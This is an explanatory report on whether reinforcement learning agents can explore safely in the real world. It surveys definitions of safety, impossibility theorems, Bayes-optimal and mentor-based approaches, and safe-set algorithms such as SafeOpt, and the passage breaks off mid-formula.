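# Can reinforcement learning agents explore safely in the real world, or only reduce the risk?

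## What exploration is, and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and seeing how much reward follows. Researchers have used it to play games, steer robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent learn without serious harm along the way. The problem hardly arises in a simulator, where the operator can restart the program after any mistake, but a mistake in the real world can be irreversible, as when a helicopter crashes.

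Researchers disagree about how much of the problem can be solved. Some cite impossibility theorems to argue that an agent that must try the unknown can never be safe. Others prove that it can be safe within limits it can check. Some aim only to make disasters rarer, and others would have the dangers encountered first by a human mentor or in a simulator. Some of this disagreement is about the word "safe", which has at least five technical meanings in this literature, and a robot can meet one of them and still be destroyed.

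### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state s of its environment, takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends only on s, a and chance. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, π. It aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … ], where E is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

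The agent starts with no information about the rewards or how the environment changes, and it learns about an action mainly by taking it. If it always repeated the action that had earned the most reward so far, it could keep choosing a mediocre action and never find a better one. So it has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them.

The simplest way to explore is to try random actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and its best-known action with probability 1 − ε. Programmers usually reduce ε during training, so the agent acts most randomly at the start, when it knows least. An example schedule in the notes for Stanford's AI course CS221 sets ε to 1 for the first third of training, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the last.

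The other standard approach is optimism. The agent assumes that whatever it has not tried is excellent, and so tries it. An algorithm called R-max does this by adding a bonus, equal to the largest reward possible in the environment, to every action whose results the agent does not yet know well. If the action turns out to be poor, the bonus disappears and the agent tries something else.

Neither method includes any attempt to avoid danger, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out. Suppose an agent is walking along the edge of a cliff, and one of its four possible actions at each step takes it over. It has learned to avoid that action when it acts on its estimates, but it explores by the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, so on each step it has a 10% chance of choosing at random among all four actions. The chance of a fatal move is therefore 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025,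 or 2.5%, per step, and the chance of surviving 100 such steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

Lowering ε reduces the risk, but it also reduces exploration. To have a 95% chance of surviving the hundred steps, the agent needs a risk of no more than about 0.05% a step, which requires an ε of about 0.2%. It then makes one random move in 500 steps and does not explore at all on four walks out of five. An optimistic agent that has not yet learned about the edge is at even greater risk. Stepping over is an untried action, so it carries the full bonus, and the agent will eventually choose it on purpose unless the other three actions already give the maximum reward.

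Later good steps can't make up for a step off the cliff, because the chances of surviving each step multiply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build their theory on this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given none so far, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Most learning theorists add payoffs instead, so one bad step lowers the total by a fixed amount that later steps can make up.

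### How theorists keep the danger out

The usual measure of performance in learning theory is regret, the reward an agent loses by not having acted optimally from the start. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can make any number of mistakes and still meet this standard. The standard makes sense only if no single mistake loses too much reward, which theorists ensure in several ways.

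Liaw and Plaut (2025) list the common assumptions in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In bandit problems, where an action earns a reward but does not change what comes next, it is enough to assume that losses are bounded. Where actions do change the state, theorists assume either that someone resets the agent to a starting state after each episode, or that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe ergodicity informally as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An ergodic environment has no traps, which are states or groups of states with poor reward that the agent can never leave. They complained that other authors presented ergodicity as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems lack it and would break long before they had explored much.

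A less obvious approach is to change the definition of regret. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe theorems that compare the agent's actions with the best actions from its current state. An agent in a trap scores perfectly by this measure, because every action there is equally bad. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same point about asymptotic optimality, a common criterion for agents in general environments. They say that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by assuming ergodicity.

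The assumptions also affect what an average means. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an agent that maximises the average per trip takes the direct one. But the 89-point average applies only if a destroyed robot is replaced before the next trip without losing points. For a single robot with no replacement, the safe route has the higher expected total by about the 23rd trip, and a robot that keeps taking the direct route is practically certain to be destroyed in the long run.

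(Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" mainly in a statistical sense: the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's long life. The two senses are related, and the robot's situation fails both, because destruction is a trap.)

None of this makes the classical theorems wrong. They describe simulators and games well, and those are where reinforcement learning had its first successes.

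### How the problem got its name

Safe exploration became a recognised research topic in the mid-2010s, building on a good deal of earlier work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorted that work into methods that change what the agent maximises, for instance by adding a penalty for risk, and methods that change how it explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk as a guide. The survey defined the field as covering problems where it matters to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. This definition leaves open what safety requires and when it has to start, and researchers disagree about both.

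A year later Amodei and colleagues made safe exploration one of five practical problems in AI safety. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that engineers often get by with hard-coded rules, such as a helicopter program that takes over near the ground and gains height. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. For an agent that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure. They still thought an agent could predict and avoid some dangers with little prior knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

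*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the problem into a small test in which a robot has to walk to a goal on an island, drawn as a grid of cells. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses one for every step. The robot is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, and the designers wanted that distance to stay above zero even during learning. They trained two agents on the paper's suite of tests. One of them, Rainbow, began with entirely random moves, and neither handled the suite satisfactorily.

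In the island test, the program resets the island after each drowning and the robot walks again. The test can show whether an agent respects a limit while learning, but the robot loses only points when it drowns. Leike and colleagues mentioned three definitions of safety from earlier papers: being able to return to a safe state, earning a minimum reward, and keeping within a side constraint. They chose the last.

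### Five meanings of "safe"

Most current definitions of safe exploration use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c(s, a) and a threshold to the ordinary model. The cost is separate from the reward and measures how dangerous or harmful an action is, and the agent must keep it within the threshold. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued for making this the standard. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but a designer can't work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

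Within this model, "safe" can mean very different things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, some of them close variants. The five meanings below cover the main differences and are ordered roughly from strict to loose.

The strictest is that no constraint violation ever happens. With ξ as the safety limit, the requirement is

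P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every step t ] = 1.

Researchers have aimed for this standard in planetary rovers and medical treatment. The corresponding standard for recoverability is that the agent can get back with certainty. Moldovan and Abbeel thought this was too strict for most environments, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system.

A high-probability guarantee allows for that bad luck:

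P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every step t ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.05. A great deal depends on which steps "every step" covers. In this report the term means every step of the whole of learning. A guarantee of 99% for each episode separately sounds stronger than 95% for the whole, but over 1,000 independent episodes, each with the full 1% risk, the chance of no violation at all is about 0.004%.

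Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a different kind of requirement, that the agent can always get back to a known state. If the operator calls off the experiment at some time T, when the agent is in state s_T, there must be a return policy π′ with

P[ the agent reaches home from s_T by following π′ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Moldovan and Abbeel require that an exploring agent be able to return, with a probability of success they write as δ. For a helicopter, this means being able to land safely whenever the operator decides to stop. The agent must also be able to choose the return policy given what it knows. They describe an agent that knows a way back exists but gives even odds to two maps, on which the way back lies in different directions. Leaving home is unsafe for that agent because it doesn't know which way back to take. Ray and colleagues object that this approach rules out good irreversible actions along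 with bad ones. Irreversibility does seem a poor general definition of harm, since handing over a parcel is irreversible too, but for machines that can break or get stuck, it captures something that a limit on cost may miss.

One can also put a cap on the worst outcomes. Let Z be the total cost of a run. The value-at-risk at level α, written VaR_α(Z), is the smallest cost that a run stays within with probability at least α. A cap on it limits how often very costly runs happen and leaves open how costly they are. The conditional value-at-risk fills that gap. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give the formula, with β as the cap:

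CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) } ≤ β.

The minimum is at ν = VaR_α(Z), and its value is the average cost in the tail. With α = 0.95, this is the average cost over the worst 5% of runs.

The loosest and most popular requirement is a cost budget, C(π) = E[Z] ≤ d, which limits only the average total cost of a run. It is popular largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can handle both. Training with cost budgets allows some violations by design, and a policy with a low average cost can occasionally produce a run with a very high one. The training method in *SHAPO* (2026) is meant to make such runs rarer.

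A very small budget does limit the chance of any violation. If each violation counts as 1 toward the budget, the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 therefore gives every run at least a 95% chance of having no violations, while a budget of 10 gives no such assurance.

Papers also combine these meanings, which makes their claims easy to misread. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove under regularity conditions that their algorithm is safe throughout learning with high probability. Here, "safe" means that the expected cost C(π) of the policy in each training episode stays within its limit d, so a single run can still exceed d by chance. Many algorithms for cost budgets have a guarantee only for the finished policy, or none at all, so the agent may exceed the limit while it learns.

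### One robot, five verdicts

The delivery robot shows how much the meanings of "safe" can differ. Suppose its destruction has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and it always takes the direct route through the crowd.

| Meaning of "safe" | Test | One trip | 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | Chance of destruction is zero | Fails (1%) | Fails (63%) |
| High-probability guarantee | Chance of no destruction is at least 95% | Passes (99%) | Fails (37%) |
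| Ability to return | Chance of getting back to the depot is at least 95% | Passes (99%) | Fails (37%) |
| Cap on worst outcomes | Average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most 0.5 | Passes (0.2) | Fails (1.0) |
| Cost budget | Average cost per trip is at most 0.05 | Passes (0.01) | Passes (0.006) |

Over one trip, the robot is safe in every sense but the strictest. Over a hundred trips, it has probably been wrecked, and it is safe only by the cost budget. Its average cost per trip has even fallen, because it can be wrecked only once. The thresholds are arbitrary, and different ones would change some of these results, but the effect of repetition would remain. Moldovan and Abbeel concluded from a similar example that safety can only be a property of policies, not of single states or actions, because an action that is acceptable once may be ruinous if repeated.

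The robot's chance of returning equals its chance of survival, so this example cannot separate the two. A simulated rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) shows the difference. The rover had to explore an area of 120 by 70 metres without driving into a crater or trying to climb a hill. A version that observed the safety limit but did not check for a way back soon got stuck at a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only that it could return. In its model of the terrain, every state was reachable from every other, so the check ruled nothing out and the rover could explore unsafely. The version that enforced both conditions covered more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

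## The view that safe exploration is a contradiction in terms

The simulated rover stayed out of the crater because its designers had given it a way to judge unvisited ground from the ground nearby. Without such help, safe exploration looks impossible. On this view, no action can be both safe and exploratory, because an agent that can't predict what an action will do can't tell whether it is safe, and an agent that can predict the result learns nothing by taking the action.

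*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) calls the danger of exploration "a deep philosophical problem", because exploring seems by its nature to mean "stepping into the unknown". A correct reward function does not remove the danger. Even if a cleaning robot's designers include a penalty for breaking a vase, the robot still has to break one to learn about the penalty. Lehman can think of only three ways for an agent to learn what is unsafe: from an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes, from labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or from experience under an overseer who blocks dangerous actions. All three depend on extensive knowledge of the domain or on a person stepping in, so Lehman suspects that nobody can solve the problem without some human oversight.

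Amodei and colleagues also trace the danger to actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. They add that cleverer exploration may be worse than random moves, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more harm. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge will inevitably break the safety requirement at times during training. Michael Cohen, first author of the best-known theorem on the subject, concludes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted entity explore instead.

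Stated informally, the argument has a gap. Someone who borrows an unfamiliar novel from a library doesn't know how it ends but risks nothing by finding out. An uncertain result implies that an action may be catastrophic only if the agent cannot tell harmless unknowns from deadly ones. Several theorists have worked out what happens to such an agent.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues reduce the problem to a single choice between two actions the agent has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and nothing the agent can observe indicates which is which.

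If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that runs for T steps and always picks the first action gets nothing when that action leads to Hell. If it tosses a fair coin instead, it gets T/2 on average, which is a regret of T/2. No strategy has a better worst case, because whichever action the agent favours may be the one that leads to Hell. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per step never shrinks. More time, memory or intelligence would not help, because the agent gets its first evidence only when it is too late to use it.

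Liaw and Plaut describe a variant in which one action has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one. A single wrong choice can then lose more reward than any number of later right choices could recover.

The problem disappears if the agent can leave Hell, since it would then spend only a step or two there. If Hell is permanent but the agent has a third action known to give half a point at every step for ever, it can avoid Hell with certainty. But it then gives up half the reward it would have got in Heaven and never learns which action leads there. To do better, it would have to try one of the other two actions and risk staying in Hell for ever.

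Plaut and colleagues conclude that any guarantee needs a further assumption, not that learning in a dangerous world is hopeless. They sort the existing assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or the agent can get help from outside. The prior knowledge may be an exact list of forbidden actions, or one policy that the agent knows to be safe.

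The example depends on perfect symmetry between the two actions. If a sign over each door were right 99 times in 100, an agent that followed the signs would end up in Hell 1% of the time. So the problem shows that an agent with no relevant knowledge cannot be guaranteed to be safe. Real agents seldom start with so little knowledge, but some designers want an agent that could succeed in any possible world, and such an agent cannot rule anything out in advance.

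### Why an agent that must try everything destroys itself

An agent facing Heaven or Hell may choose correctly by luck, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a large class of agents in dangerous environments will eventually come to harm with probability 1.

Their agent acts in an unknown environment that never resets and may have infinitely many states. The only restriction is that the environment be computable, meaning that some program could calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. This enormous class includes, for example, an environment that rewards the agent only when its latest action correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite".

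Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write h for the history up to time t, and V(π, ν, h) for the value of policy π in environment ν after that history. The value is a weighted average of the rewards that π can expect from then on, with less weight on the distant future, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Let V*(ν, h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

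V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero.

This standard is so weak that even an agent in a trap can meet it. Low regret is a much stronger requirement, and theorists already knew that algorithms that achieve it in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues show that even the weaker standard is enough to doom an agent.

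They make one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent can still receive maximal rewards repeatedly, but not for nearly all of the future that counts toward that value.

The proof starts with a "Try Everything" lemma. For any plan that a computer could carry out, any number of steps m, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

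To see why, suppose that the plan is to press a red button in a certain room. The agent has pressed it 1,000 times with poor results and never presses it again, although it keeps coming back to the room. Now consider a second environment, identical to the true one except that the 1,001st press brings maximal reward for ever. The agent behaves the same way and earns the same rewards in both, because they differ only after a press that it never makes. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent enters the room, since Heaven is one press away. The agent's own value stays clearly below 1, because it earns only what it would have earned in the true environment, which has no Heaven. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. But the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including this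 one, so it cannot have stopped pressing the button.

The second step uses the same arithmetic as the walk along the cliff. Suppose that destruction remains accessible, meaning that some recognisable situation recurs forever and some k-step plan from there would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows this plan infinitely many times. Its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

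So with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or destruction stops being accessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot that had lost every opportunity to destroy itself would have lost much else too, and note that mental hospitals regard even a pen as giving a patient the capacity for self-destruction. They prove nearly the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents: either the agent is destroyed, or its opportunities for destruction no longer make up a steady share of its time.

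The theorem holds for any event, good or bad, so Cohen and colleagues don't have to define destruction. A reader may take it to mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. They also checked the three asymptotically optimal agents they found most interesting, which explore in quite different ways. One, the Thompson sampling agent, picks a theory of its environment at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if the theory were true. All three try everything, even in environments that contain a Heaven. In a simulated grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap, the agents explored until they fell into one.

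Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose such general environments. They regard the difficulty as fundamental, but if the result held only for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, one could hope that better AI would remove it, as better AI might stop self-driving cars from crashing.

But the theorem concerns an infinite future and gives no rate. These agents explore less and less often as they learn, and the proof doesn't give the probability that one survives its first ten years, which may be all that a robot's owner wants. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. An agent in a padded room where nothing can break it satisfies the theorem without being harmed, and Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program that cannot destroy itself shouldn't be called incapacitated. The conclusion is bleak only for an agent whose surroundings stay dangerous, but most places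 where one would put a robot do stay dangerous.

### An agent that may decline to act

The agents in that theorem never leave anything untried. Liaw and Plaut ask how much an agent gains if it always has the option of doing nothing.

In each of the T rounds in their model, the agent receives an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation, and either commits or abstains. Committing means following a policy that it learned beforehand and that works well in familiar situations. This earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing about what committing would have earned. The distance of x from the origin, written ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the situation is, and committing at the origin earns a positive reward. The reward for committing can change by at most L points per unit of distance, so similar situations have similar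 results.

Liaw and Plaut begin with an agent that commits in the first round whatever the input is. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and extreme inputs are so common that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite, as in some heavy-tailed distributions. The expected loss in the first round is at least L times that average, minus 1, so it is also infinite. The same holds if the agent commits with some fixed probability or waits a fixed number of rounds first. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action once. The condition on the inputs is severe, and this proof doesn't work if the average is finite. Even under that condition, the theorem shows a problem only for agents that explore without regard to how unfamiliar the situation is.

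Their other impossibility theorem applies to cautious agents as well. Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the origin, and that the agent may be in either of two worlds. In the bad world, committing earns 1 − L‖x‖. In the good world it always earns 1. With L = 1 and T = 100, each commitment in the bad world earns 1 − 100 = −99. The agent can find out which world it is in only by committing once. Leaving noise aside, its choices come to this:

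| Strategy | Regret in the bad world | Regret in the good world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit once, then do whatever proved better | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Never commit | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Waiting before the first commitment only adds to the loss in the good world, and choosing between the two strategies at random gives an average between 49.5 and 50. With T = 1,000, the two strategies average 499.5 and 500. Regret grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

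The agent in the second row is still perfectly safe, because it never commits and so never suffers a loss. In the good world, it only forgoes 100 points. The theorem therefore rules out guaranteeing both safety and near-optimal reward, but it does not rule out guaranteeing safety alone. The construction is also artificial in one respect, because the inputs are more distant the longer the agent is going to run (the larger T is). If the inputs instead come from one fixed distribution, the share of them beyond a given distance shrinks towards zero as that distance grows, and an agent can exploit that.

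Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that does so. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T and always abstains outside it. For T = 10,000 the radius is about 9.2. The algorithm then divides the region into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), which is about 0.046 when each situation is a single number. Within a cube, the agent keeps committing unless

μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0.

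Here μ̂ is the average reward of the k commitments the agent has made in the cube so far. The term γ(k) allows for noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and the last term allows for differences in reward within the cube. The agent abandons a cube only when even this generous estimate is negative.

Inside the trusted region, the agent uses ordinary optimistic exploration and still makes mistakes, but the region limits their size. The expected reward for committing is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, the expected loss from any commitment in the region is therefore at most about 9.3 points, which the agent can make up over 10,000 rounds.

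Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus T times the share of inputs outside the trusted region. If the share of inputs beyond distance r is 1/r, the average distance is infinite, so an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. By contrast, over a million rounds the cautious agent abstains on about 7% of inputs and forgoes at most 1 point each time. The bound is much weaker when n, the number of values needed to describe a situation, is large. With n = 10 the exponent is already 11/12, and at 1 the agent's average loss would stop shrinking. Liaw and Plaut accept that their result is most meaningful for small n.

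The guarantee also requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The inputs must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the agent must know L and the level of noise. It must also know T, although a standard trick removes this requirement. If the true value of L is 100 and the designers entered 1, a mistake inside the trusted region can lose about 926 points instead of 9.3. The agent must also always have a safe way of doing nothing, which a helicopter in flight does not have. Liaw and Plaut point out that no single error in their model is irreparable in every case, because any finite loss becomes small if the run is long enough. They suggest true traps as a subject for later work. The algorithm shows that an agent can explore cautiously where large losses are possible, but a robot that can be wrecked only once needs a stronger guarantee.

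### Giving up optimality in every world

The theorem about destruction applies only to agents that aim to be optimal in every computable world, so designers can avoid its conclusion by giving up that aim, as the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out to Cohen. Cohen and colleagues mention an idealised agent called AIXI, devised by Hutter, which gives every computable environment a prior probability, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on average, given that prior. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may at some point stop exploring because the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call "reasonable behavior". Dai asked why they concluded that artificial agents need something like parents, and not that designers should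 aim for Bayes-optimality.

In a worked example from Cohen and colleagues, such an agent gives up exploration. At every step it chooses between two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it always gives 0. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the reward always being 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible step i = 0, 1, 2, …. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

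At step 0 there is a probability of 1/4 that the unknown action already pays. If the agent tries it once and returns to the familiar action on failure, the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

That is more than the 0.5 it gets by never trying, so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose that the agent tries the unknown action at step 100 and earns 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if a success were certain in all the remaining cases, another trial would be worth at most

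(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. If the unknown action in fact begins to pay at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its existence. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep checking.

Dai thus rejects the premise that a good agent must keep trying everything, but does not dispute that an untried action may be deadly. Without the rejected premise, the lemma fails and destruction is no longer certain.

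Cohen granted that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no reason to think it strikes the right balance. How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Cohen thought that if a trusted mentor can steer the agent towards situations where the trade-off is milder, designers might as well use one. Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor.

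Cohen's doubt seems justified, because a Bayes-optimal agent need not give survival any special weight. Suppose an agent is certain to receive a reward of 0.5 per step forever. It can instead take an action that gives it 1 per step forever with probability 0.51 and otherwise destroys it, leaving it with 0. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.51 per step, so the agent takes it and accepts a 49% chance of destruction. Under Dai's proposal, the proof that the agent must meet with disaster no longer applies, but the designers would still have to supply a prior and a way of valuing destruction that make the agent acceptably careful.

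### Unknown in one respect, known in another

The lemma relies on taking seriously a possibility most people would dismiss, that a button might bring everlasting bliss on the 1,001st press after failing a thousand times. Cohen has accepted that one can be pretty sure the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, but maintains that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent either to risk destruction or to give up knowledge, and perhaps good policies too.

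Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the choice is always so stark. Once an agent has a good model of the world and reasonable confidence in it, it can explore where it is uncertain about the result but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. Shah gives the example of trying an unfamiliar food, where a person may have no idea whether they will like it but still be confident that it is not poisonous.

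This answers the original argument more directly than Dai's reply does. Shah accepts that an agent should not act unless it is confident that the result won't be catastrophic, but argues that it can be uncertain about the result without being uncertain about safety. If Shah is right, safe exploration is not a contradiction in terms, since a single clear case is enough to show that it is possible. Lehman had already observed that people often explore new possibilities relatively unharmed, sometimes because they first think through whether a new strategy would be catastrophic. The claim by Hao and colleagues that violations are inevitable without full or perfect knowledge is also too strong, because the simulated rover avoided them with partial knowledge.

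Shah concedes, however, that learning algorithms usually explore much more crudely than this, and suggests calling this kind "model-based exploration". Shah also agrees with Cohen that an agent held to zero violations from the start would need a mentor or parent that already met the standard. The food example is convincing because other people have eaten the food before. An equally curious person who tried unfamiliar mushrooms in a forest without a guidebook would not be exploring safely.

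The agent also has to be confident that the whole series of experiments is safe, which is possible if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the first exploratory action carries a 2.5% risk of catastrophe and each later one half the risk of the one before. The total risk then never exceeds 5%, even over infinitely many actions. An asymptotically optimal agent in a world that stays dangerous can't reduce its risks this way, because it has to keep returning to every plan forever. An agent that explores only where it has increasingly strong grounds for confidence could, if its risk estimates are right.

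Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. By Dai's standard he was right to leave the question open, since the chance of success was tiny and the jump would probably have killed him. Shah's approach would have let him test the idea by jumping from a chair. But he could learn about a jump from a roof this way only if results change gradually with height. A child who believed that flight begins at some particular height would have learned nothing from the chair.

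## The view that an agent can explore safely within what it can verify

Many researchers design agents for settings where results do change gradually. They give the agent a safe seed, which is a state or policy known to be safe before learning starts, and a regularity assumption, which limits how much safety can differ between similar situations. From these, the agent can work out that certain places it has never visited must be safe, which turns Shah's reply into a calculation. The agent then takes measurements there and uses them to work out which places further on are safe.

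People often learn dangerous skills this way. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely leaves the ground, then puts it straight back down. For a long time the novice stays so low that shutting the helicopter down would still land it safely.

### Acting only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel turn their rule about getting home into an algorithm. The designer chooses the required probability of return, called the safety level, and the agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might be. Checking exactly whether any policy satisfies the rule is NP-hard, so it can take too long in large environments. They replace the rule with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly.

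The agent first finds the best way home from every state and makes a cautious estimate of the chance that it will work. To do this, it averages all the environments it considers possible and subtracts a penalty wherever they differ on where an action leads. It then looks for the policy that earns the largest exploration bonus while keeping the cautious estimate at or above the safety level. After every step, it updates its belief and repeats both calculations.

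One test environment is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one case, an attractive move leads to a place where the only way back crosses an unseen square. One of the five possible heights would block the path, so the chance of getting back is 80%. The agent stays away when the safety level is 100% and makes the move if the level is low enough, although the penalty makes it overestimate the risk by a factor of two. In another case, the agent first rejects a move because it knows no way back, then accepts it after seeing more of the map from elsewhere.

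Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a map of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could measure the height of distant ground, less accurately the further away it was. They ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and recorded how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured as entropy:

| Safety level | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
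| 70% | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

Caution slowed the rover down, but the rover with no safety rule learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 100% was impossible on this terrain. A rover that planned with the average environment, without the penalty for disagreement, did as badly as the one with no rule, even with its safety level set to 98%.

The permitted risks can add up over long runs, because the algorithm treats the agent's current position as home each time it makes a new plan and so applies the level to each plan separately. The probabilities also come from the agent's own belief, so a rover that is badly wrong about the terrain could be confident of a way back that does not exist. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, add that a policy satisfying the rule may not exist, and that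 the agent is not guaranteed to finish exploring. They obtained stronger guarantees by starting with a simpler problem.

### Growing a safe set from its edge

The SafeOpt algorithm chooses repeatedly from a finite list of options, such as the possible settings of a medical device. A choice does not affect which options are available next, so the agent can't get stuck. Each option x has an unknown safety value g(x), where higher is safer, and the agent must never choose an option with g(x) below a limit ξ. Each choice gives the agent one noisy measurement of g(x), which in the original version is also the reward.

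SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a probability distribution over smooth functions. Given the measurements so far, the model provides a best estimate μ(x) for every option, tried or untried, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured options and large far from them. The algorithm combines these into a confidence interval, μ(x) ± b·σ(x), and keeps the tightest lower bound l(x) and upper bound u(x) it has found for each option.

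The safe set S starts as the safe seed. At each round t it becomes

Sₜ = { x′ : l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ξ for some x in Sₜ₋₁ },

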